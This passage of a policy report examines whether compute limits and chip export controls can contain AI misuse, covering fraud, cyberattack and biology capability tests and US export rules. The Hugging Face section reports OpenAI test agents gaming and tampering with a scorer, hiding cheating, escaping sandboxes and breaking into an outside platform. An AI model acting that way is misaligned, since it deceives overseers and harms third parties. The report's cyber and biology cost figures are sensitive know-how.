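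Whether small developers catch up therefore depends on the measure, and the choice of measure should depend on what people need the model to do. A programmer who checks an agent's work every few hours will eventually find little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, but a programmer who wants to hand over ever longer projects will always prefer the expensive model.

The theorems describe the long run and give no dates. Convergence also depends on how much progress followers share in. Companies may keep new methods secret, and the retraining experiments suggest that small runs have gained less from new methods than large ones have. If, as a result, the follower's effective compute in the example grows only 2-fold a year while the leader's still grows 12-fold, the loss gap peaks at 0.44 and is still 0.21 at year 15, about five times as large as in the original example. Fogelson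 and colleagues rightly point out that the gap still disappears eventually, as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely, but a policy has to work in the years before that.

### Fixed thresholds and contests

Some harms need only a fixed level of ability. If a model is good enough to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, the novice is just as dangerous even if a much better model exists. Fogelson and colleagues give other possible examples, such as reliably reproducing a software vulnerability or automating a phishing campaign. Followers eventually reach any such threshold, so limits on compute can delay the harm but can't prevent it permanently.

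In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept falling. At first, inspectors could just watch enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which can concentrate on a few enormous training runs, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, which have to cover more people every year. Policies to prevent terrorist misuse are of the second kind.

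Other harms depend on how the attacker's model compares with the defender's, as when a hacker tries to break into a network and its owner tries to keep the hacker out. Chess shows the difference between absolute and relative performance. A cheap phone can beat the world champion, so a small budget has long been enough to beat humans, but extra computing still helps against another chess program.

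Researchers often model such contests by giving each side a strength, γ. The probability that the defender wins is

γ_defender ÷ (γ_defender + γ_attacker)

Studies of board games have found that strength grows as a power of training compute, C. Suppose it grows as C^0.15, and the defender uses the leader's model from the example while the attacker uses the follower's. The defender then wins 58% of encounters at year 2, 70% at year 5 and 92% at year 15. In this case, the leader's growing compute advantage protects people even while the loss gap closes.

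But an attacker can usually try more than once. If a defender wins 92% of encounters, an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts gets through at least once about 80% of the time. A lead in capability protects people well only if it is large, or if the defender can detect failed attempts and stop the attacker from trying again.

Attackers and defenders may also need different abilities. One model might be better at finding vulnerabilities and another at writing patches or spotting intruders. Fogelson and colleagues note that their theory can't determine which side gains more when both kinds spread. Pilz and colleagues expect some fields to favour the attacker however capable the defender's model is. For example, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

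A better model also has to reach the people who need protection. Security software may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, and a system that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages. Leading companies may have no commercial reason to build such tools, so Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to pay for them.

Advanced models could also cause harm without a malicious user or a contest, if they turn out to be hard to control. A cautious leader might decide not to deploy such a model, but efficiency gains would still let more developers build a similar one each year, and only one of them would have to be careless. Fogelson and colleagues describe a more hopeful view, in which many well-behaved models help contain the few that aren't. Whether the spread of capability is alarming then depends on whether a single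 bad model is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The lag as time to prepare

For threshold harms, a leader's head start gives everyone else time. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which trusted organisations can learn how powerful models behave before those models are widespread. They add that it also lets a small group accumulate power.

Bernardi and colleagues describe how a society could use the time to adapt. Most AI safety policy is meant to change which capabilities exist or who can get them. Adaptation means reducing the damage a capability does, on the assumption that it will spread. To prepare for an attack on a power grid, for example, a government can make the attempt harder or riskier, such as through agreements to track and prosecute attackers (avoidance). It can use AI to find and patch weaknesses so that the attempt fails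 (defence). It can also give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid so that a successful attack does less harm (remedy).

They describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which people identify a risk, work out how it would lead to harm, choose responses, carry them out, and measure whether they worked. Early information lets this cycle start sooner. For instance, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, had already begun funding work to protect infrastructure in anticipation of AI that finds software vulnerabilities. Staged release, in which a company gradually gives more users access to a new model, also allows more time to adapt.

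Toner calls the interval an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Better forecasts and tests can lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier, and delaying open release can postpone its end. She supports such delays as long as nobody expects them to last indefinitely. Her suggestions for using the time include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping infrastructure companies rework their security, though she offers these only as a sketch and isn't an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity.

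The buffer lasts only as long as the quickest route to the capability takes. In the theoretical models, a developer on a small fixed budget is years behind, but open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only two to six months at release. Someone who would have to wait five years to train a model with a given capability may therefore be able to download one after four months.

Four months gives society little time to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood, and they worry that AI will raise problems faster than institutions can respond. Large software companies can issue a patch within days, but a hospital with old equipment and no security staff can't replace its systems in four months. A new vaccine or a law on DNA screening normally takes even longer.

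In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the short lag favours adaptation. They reason that if restrictions can gain only a few months, governments should invest in defences that work wherever the threat comes from. They also warn that a single breakthrough that made training cheap could leave a society relying on restrictions alone badly exposed. Their main precedent is software that searches for security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download, yet they became standard equipment for defenders, who have better access to the systems they test.

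The precedent is encouraging for well-run software companies, but Kapoor and Narayanan concede that teenagers could take down major websites for a period in the early internet. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time. A short lag also weakens their own proposal, because if a few months is too short for restrictions to matter, it is usually too short for preparation as well. Preparation has to start before the capability appears, so it must consist of measures that are useful against many threats. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend such measures but doubt that the US government is good at them. Adaptation needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order.

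The hardest cases are attacks that have no good defence. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan would focus defences on the physical steps, since an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. That helps as long as those steps remain difficult and suppliers check their customers. Pilz and colleagues are less confident and think governments may need to prepare restrictions, including moratoria on particular areas of research, for capabilities that strongly favour the attacker. The access effect weakens such restrictions over time, as in Toner's uranium example, so they would have to cover more people each year to stay effective.

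Toner doesn't claim that buffers will be long enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. If several dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, during economic and political upheaval, she is pessimistic about our chances of adapting. She still prefers preparation to permanent restriction, and wants large projects to begin as soon as a threat is foreseeable. She is much less confident that adaptation would help with AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience of adapting to anything like that.

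## Tests of dangerous capability: which actors can do what

The compute needed for a dangerous capability depends on the kind of harm. Models small enough to run on a home computer can already write scams and propaganda, while breaking into well-built software still requires a model near the frontier. In biology, much of the difficulty is laboratory work, where even a very good model helps only indirectly. The first premise, that dangerous capability requires a lot of compute, is therefore wrong for some harms and partly right for others.

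### Persuasion and fraud

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated the computing power needed for online campaigns, including disinformation botnets, sexual extortion and voice-cloning fraud. For each type, Puri took a historical case, listed the text, images and audio that an attacker would have to generate, and measured the computing power needed for each piece on a V100 chip from 2017. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware, and ten V100s provided more computing power than the upper estimate for any campaign. Ten second-hand V100s cost a few thousand dollars, and US export rules don't restrict them.

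A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar answer. A 7-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so a million posts of 200 tokens each take about 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 running at a tenth of its top speed could generate them in eight hours, for about $21 in rent.

Puri's simulations assume that small models can deceive or persuade people, and the experiments Puri cites mostly support this. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people recognised fake faces and voices only about 60% of the time. The evidence on phishing is less direct. Claude 3.5 wrote targeted phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts, and several open models with under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in a public ranking based on users' votes. That ranking doesn't measure skill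 at deception, but any recent model can easily write a short, plausible email.

Stricter compute limits wouldn't do much to prevent this fraud. Puri also measured some ordinary workloads, such as transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures, and found that each took more compute than any of the campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the fraud would also stop this legitimate work. A fraudster's remaining obstacles are mostly outside the model, such as getting fake accounts past a platform's checks and collecting the money without being caught.

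The amount of harm AI has added is harder to estimate. The FBI put losses from business email scams at $2.9 billion in 2023 and named generative AI as a key driver, but reports of such attacks rarely identify the models the criminals used.

### Cyberattack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short security tasks and on simulated networks. One network, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from about seven months earlier on The Last Ones.

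Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and did better. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), together tested it on The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, and measures how far a model gets from triggering a flaw towards taking control of the target. The figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except the closed models' average ExploitBench score, which comes from The Decoder.

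| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | not reported | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, out of 10 attempts | not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The closed models did much better than Kimi K3, especially on the hardest step. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which stay on for the public. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so the gap is smaller for a criminal using the public versions.

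Kimi K3 completed the attack once, so an open model can take over a small, weakly defended company network on its own once someone gives it a way in. Real networks may be harder to take over, because The Last Ones has no defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms and contains a route its designers put there on purpose.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one suite of long attack scenarios. A few months later, closed models solved some of the scenarios, and Kimi K3 has now done so too.

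### Removing the attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and described an attempt to make it worse at hacking before releasing the weights. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had steadily improved at finding and exploiting flaws as Moonshot scaled up post-training, though the company hadn't set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

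Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without this material. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, and a model gets three attempts to take control of each program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports Moonshot's scores for two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
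| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the attack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Much of the skill evidently comes with general coding ability, which no developer wants to remove. Removing the material also makes less difference to attackers because DeepSeek's open model scores higher and is cheap to run. These scores aren't comparable with those on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 never gained full control. Moonshot's test supplies the source code and a hint, and its targets may be easier.

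Moonshot says open-weight models shouldn't be more capable of cyberattacks than the best model already available. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, but it bases this on an internal test that outsiders can't run. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model because of the security risk, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work. Delaying a release helps only if every company near the open-weight frontier does the same.

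For an individual, the remaining requirement is skill. Chaos Labs' *Open Model Offensive Cyber* describes how one researcher used Kimi K3 to find new flaws in Redis, a widely used database program, and develop ways to exploit them. An attacker can exploit the best-described flaws only with existing access to the database and powerful permissions, so they don't open up just any server on the internet. This is a single case, and the researcher knew what to look for.

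Pretraining a model of Kimi K3's size is far beyond what a criminal group can do, but running one is much easier. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, so they fit on three servers with eight H100s apiece. Renting all three servers costs about $66 an hour.

### Specialised biological models

Some biological models take very little compute to train. AlphaFold's 10^20 FLOP would cost about $190 on rented H100s at October 2026 prices, if the chips reached 40% of their top speed.

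More recent models are larger. EvolutionaryScale's 2024 protein model, ESM3, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. The Arc Institute's 2025 DNA model, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the factor-of-six rule. Renting chips for these runs would cost roughly $2 million for ESM3 and $4 million for Evo 2. That is 1% to 2% of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run, so a limit designed for the largest general models would not cover either.

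Such models are most useful to trained biologists, who know what to ask for and how to test the protein or stretch of DNA a model suggests. They don't teach a beginner to work in a laboratory. General-purpose chatbots might, which is why most human trials study them.

### Trials of whether AI helps novices in biology

AI models substantially help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts with internet access on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90%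 of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

A laboratory trial gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who took part for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

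Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group.

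*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports, from chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, that novices failed partly because many lacked a workable plan. Many readers had concluded that they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. One task required participants to choose pieces of DNA before assembling them, a computational problem that a good model should solve. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate among those with a workable plan could have been as high as 41%.

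The models in the trial often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. METR (2026) notes that in mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 was already beating 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial is good evidence about models from that time but weaker evidence about current ones, so someone should repeat it with current models.

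The laboratory scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial partly supports them, since five beginners completed the core tasks in two months without any AI. But the beginners had a fully equipped laboratory, and Hong and colleagues supplied the materials. An attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention.

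Automation could eventually reduce the need for skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with equipment failures, and the demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, without cells or animals. Turner notes that the study doesn't show a novice could use AutoDNA for dangerous work.

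Experts may gain more than novices from current models, because they can recognise bad advice and carry out good advice. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic with 33 PhD-level biologists, those who used its models scored 0.64 on planning a dangerous biological scenario, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully viable.

Compute does not hold back a would-be biological attacker who already has access to a capable model. Participants in the AI group each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the trial. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long, at $10 per million tokens, one participant's answers would cost $18 in total.

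### What a model gains after training

Training compute also predicts a model's abilities less well than it used to, because users can improve a finished model without retraining it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gains from extra computing when the model is used, from systems built around the model, and from assets that the original developer doesn't have.

Extra computing power lets a model reason for longer or make many attempts and combine the best parts. With one such method, a 4-billion-parameter Alibaba model performed as well as o3-mini, a much stronger OpenAI reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Goemans and colleagues say extra computing power can make up for a weaker model only within limits, but it narrows the gap between frontier models and the ones just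 behind.

Software built around a model can give it tools, a memory and other agents to work with. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system for misusing Anthropic's coding agent. Designing and testing such a system takes expertise and a lot of inference, but anyone can copy the design once it is public.

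An actor's assets include secret data and special equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute would. For example, a government with a collection of undisclosed software flaws could make an ordinary open model much more dangerous than any public test would suggest.

Longer reasoning and teams of agents move the expense from training to inference, so they strengthen an attack on one target more easily than attacks on thousands. By AISI's figures, a 100-million-token attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

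Suppose Kimi K3 costs the same as GLM-5.2 to run. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, so a successful attack would cost about $460 on average:

$46 per attempt ÷ 0.1 successes per attempt = $460

An individual can afford to break into one such network. Breaking into a thousand would cost about $460,000, which is more than most individuals have but within reach of a successful criminal group. Epoch AI found that the price of a given capability on ordinary benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. If the price of these attacks fell at the same rate, the same thousand would cost about $35,000 a year later.

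More attempts help only if each one has some chance of success. An attacker could run V4-Pro almost 39 times for the price of one GLM-5.2 run, but V4-Pro usually stalled early on The Last Ones. Money for inference therefore makes the most difference to someone who already has a capable model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Leading developers have the strongest models and can run thousands of copies of them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models and data, though nobody had told them to.

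Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings under the same title.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which required them to exploit flaws in programs and retrieve hidden codes as proof. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. On 8 July one of them concluded that its task had no legitimate solution and set up a message board on an internal server that other agents could reach. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours, and they soon worked out how the test generated its codes.

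The agents found a way to cheat but wrongly expected that the automatic scorer would disqualify them for it, so they spent days trying to disguise the cheating. They tried to tamper with the scorer and with the records of their own actions, and some ended their runs on purpose so that others could learn how the scorer reacted.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. One agent found login credentials for the platform and later devised a way to extract files from its servers. Within hours, hundreds of other agents were using it. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. The reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked. An unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

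The investigation covered little beyond that week. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the full extent of the breach. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July.

A policy that concentrates compute in a few companies relies on those companies to keep their models under control. In this case, the danger came from a model that belonged to one of the world's best-resourced developers and that no outsider could have obtained. An ordinary attacker would also have struggled to pay for 700 capable agents working at once. The agents were not trying to harm anyone, but a similar effort with another goal, or against a hospital or a power company, could have done serious damage.

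Developers other than OpenAI have this problem too. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Constantin mentions that Kimi K3 also escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. As such models spread, people with far fewer safeguards than OpenAI will run them.

### What each kind of actor can reach

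A well-funded company is the smallest actor that can realistically train a model near the frontier. SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026) says that Moonshot reportedly raised $500 million in December 2025. At October 2026 prices, that would rent enough chips for about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP if none of it went to staff or experiments. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum that the company couldn't simply scale up its compute and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. A company like this has little reason to attack anyone, so it matters here mainly because it can publish a model that gives everyone else the capability.

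A middle-sized state could pay for a similar training run but may not need one, because it can adapt an open model using its own secret data or build small models for particular military tasks. Gupta and Reddie describe a dataset from China for training a model to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Object detection models of this kind take far less compute than language models.

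States also have laboratories and trained staff, so the obstacles that stop a novice in biology don't stop them. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which argues that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that other governments mostly have to deter a state programme.

The costs below use the rental prices of October 2026.

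| Actor | Realistic route | Rough compute and money | What still stands in the way | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Runs an open model at home or on rented chips | No training; about $10,000 for a home machine, or $22 to $66 an hour for servers | Skill; in biology, also a laboratory and materials; too little inference for mass attacks | Fair for fraud; one public case in cyber; one large biology trial, with 2025 models |
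| Criminal group | Removes an open model's safeguards, adds tools and runs many copies | Up to about 10^22 FLOP of further training ($19,000), plus tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for inference | Active defenders, the cost of attacking many targets, and staying hidden while collecting money | Fair for fraud; weaker for network attacks, because the tests had no defenders |
| Funded company | Trains its own model, partly on the outputs of stronger ones | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP; $2 million to $190 million for a final run, and more for experiments | Experienced engineers, a supply of chips, and exposure to the law | Strong: DeepSeek and Moonshot have done it |
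| Middle-sized state | Adapts an open model with secret data, or trains small specialised ones | Up to about 10^24 FLOP; $2 million in rent, or $26 million to buy a thousand chips | Scarce researchers, keeping large purchases secret, and fear of retaliation | Weak: mostly inference from prices and a few military examples |
| Leading developer or great power | Trains frontier models and runs thousands of agents | Around 10^26 FLOP or more for the largest runs; billions of dollars a year | Few technical obstacles; for a state, deterrence; for a developer, its control over its own agents | Strong on capability; weak on how often accidents happen, because companies control access to the records |

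## Export controls: what withholding chips has achieved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the largest real-world test of the second premise, that large amounts of compute can be detected and withheld. The test is imperfect because the US government repeatedly changed the rules, including relaxing some of them, and because for years Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy.

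### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need an export licence. As Gupta and Reddie explain, the rules of October 2022 limited a chip's processing power and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, to slow China's military modernisation. Nvidia could still sell Chinese customers the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. In October 2023 the bureau tightened the controls on both buying and making advanced chips. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data, and more chipmaking equipment, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

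The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. The rule would have given close allies easy access to chips, set compute quotas for many other countries and controlled exports of some models' weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In December 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to selected Chinese customers under a revenue-sharing arrangement.

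The H200 is an odd chip to exempt if the aim is to limit how many AI agents China can run, because its advantage over the H100 is in running large models.

The next changes concerned chips outside China. By June 2026 the bureau had clarified that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia need a licence too. *Senators Urge Tightening of Rules on Chip Contract Manufacturers* (2026) reports that experts still worried about front companies. Renting chips was a bigger gap. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains.

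The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close that gap. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau decides case by case. Data centres that already rent out that much compute to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

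The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies building there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

Congress may soon tighten export controls further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The administration was still allowing sales of the older H200 case by case. Beijing had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

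### How much compute the rental rule leaves

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" compute as a total processing performance of 12,000,000. This unit multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

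1,000 × 16 = 16,000 per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

A data centre can therefore rent about 750 H100s, or around 330 of the newer B200s, to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold. Renting 750 H100s costs about $1.5 million a month at October 2026 prices. The table shows how long they would take to do some of the training jobs described earlier.

| Job | Chip-hours | Time on 750 H100s |
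|---|---|---|
| Turning DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 | 147,000 | 8 days |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million | 5 months |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP | about 70 million | over 10 years |

The limit is well suited to stopping someone from renting enough compute at one site for a frontier-scale training run. It still allows enough compute to train a model that would have been strong two years ago, and to do much of the further training that improves an existing open model.

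A customer could use more compute without exceeding the allowance by splitting the work among data centres. The bureau adds up the compute of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit. Ten unrelated providers that each rent 700 chips to the same customer may not fit that description. Reinforcement learning would suit this arrangement because it can run on scattered hardware.

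The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. Chinese internet companies run very large ones on chips that can also train language models. A data centre operator would have to know what its customer is running to tell an exempt job from a forbidden one, and cloud companies generally promise not to inspect what their customers run.

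Enforcement depends on what sellers know about their customers. The bureau tells data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. A careful seller can do that for an established company, but it is harder for a new company with a local director and hidden backers, and a seller who wants the business has little reason to look closely. Foreign governments do have a reason to care, because the bureau threatens import restrictions and new licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion.

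### How chips reach China anyway

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. Reports say it made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia for AI chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, told Congress in a written statement that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). After about 11 hours of questioning in the House, he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up there but said the company hadn't known (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

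That confirms that chips leaked, but not how many. If all $12 billion had gone to H100s at $26,000 each, Megaspeed would have received about 460,000. The real number is probably lower, because some of the money would have paid for servers and newer chips cost more. But even a tenth of that, 46,000 chips, could do a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, so a control that stopped 90% of the chips going to a single large customer could still let through enough for a frontier model.

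Smuggling is hard to measure because smugglers avoid leaving records. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that smuggled chips may not appear in the financial and supply-chain records that investigators normally use. Prosecutions cover only the smugglers whom investigators catch, so they give a minimum estimate of smuggling. Comparing the chips a buyer purchased with those it can show an inspector would give a better estimate, but only for buyers who allow inspections. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to track advanced chips (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

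Barnett thinks newly made chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them, though most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. The second premise therefore holds best when chips leave the factory and gets weaker with each resale. A government that wants to know where chips are needs to start recording them when they are made, because it can't easily trace them later.

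Renting chips didn't require smuggling. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In these cases the data centre's owner could see the compute and knew who was paying for it, and the US government hadn't clearly forbidden the rental. The bureau now suggests that some earlier arrangements may already have broken the rules, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

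The remaining route is for Chinese companies to design their own chips and have them made in a factory in China or abroad. The controls on equipment and high-bandwidth memory are meant to hold back Chinese factories. For foreign factories, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks on who is ordering advanced chips. If the designer isn't on an approved list, the factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in a restricted country.

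Every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company can't buy is a possible sale for a Chinese chipmaker, and the income helps that chipmaker improve. Controls on finished chips can therefore reduce China's compute in the short run but help it become independent of American suppliers later. Whether the second effect outweighs the first depends largely on how well the controls on chipmaking equipment work.

### Whether the shortage has slowed Chinese developers

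The critics' strongest evidence is that Chinese companies keep producing excellent models. Gupta and Reddie cite DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, both trained on chips that complied with the controls. Since then, Moonshot has released a model that matched a leading American one from about two months earlier.

These models show that the controls didn't prevent strong training runs, but they are weak evidence of how much compute China has. A country with 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 would have had the equivalent of about 160,000 H100s, enough for six simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. A large country with good engineers would therefore likely produce an excellent model whether it had 1% of the world's chips or 30%.

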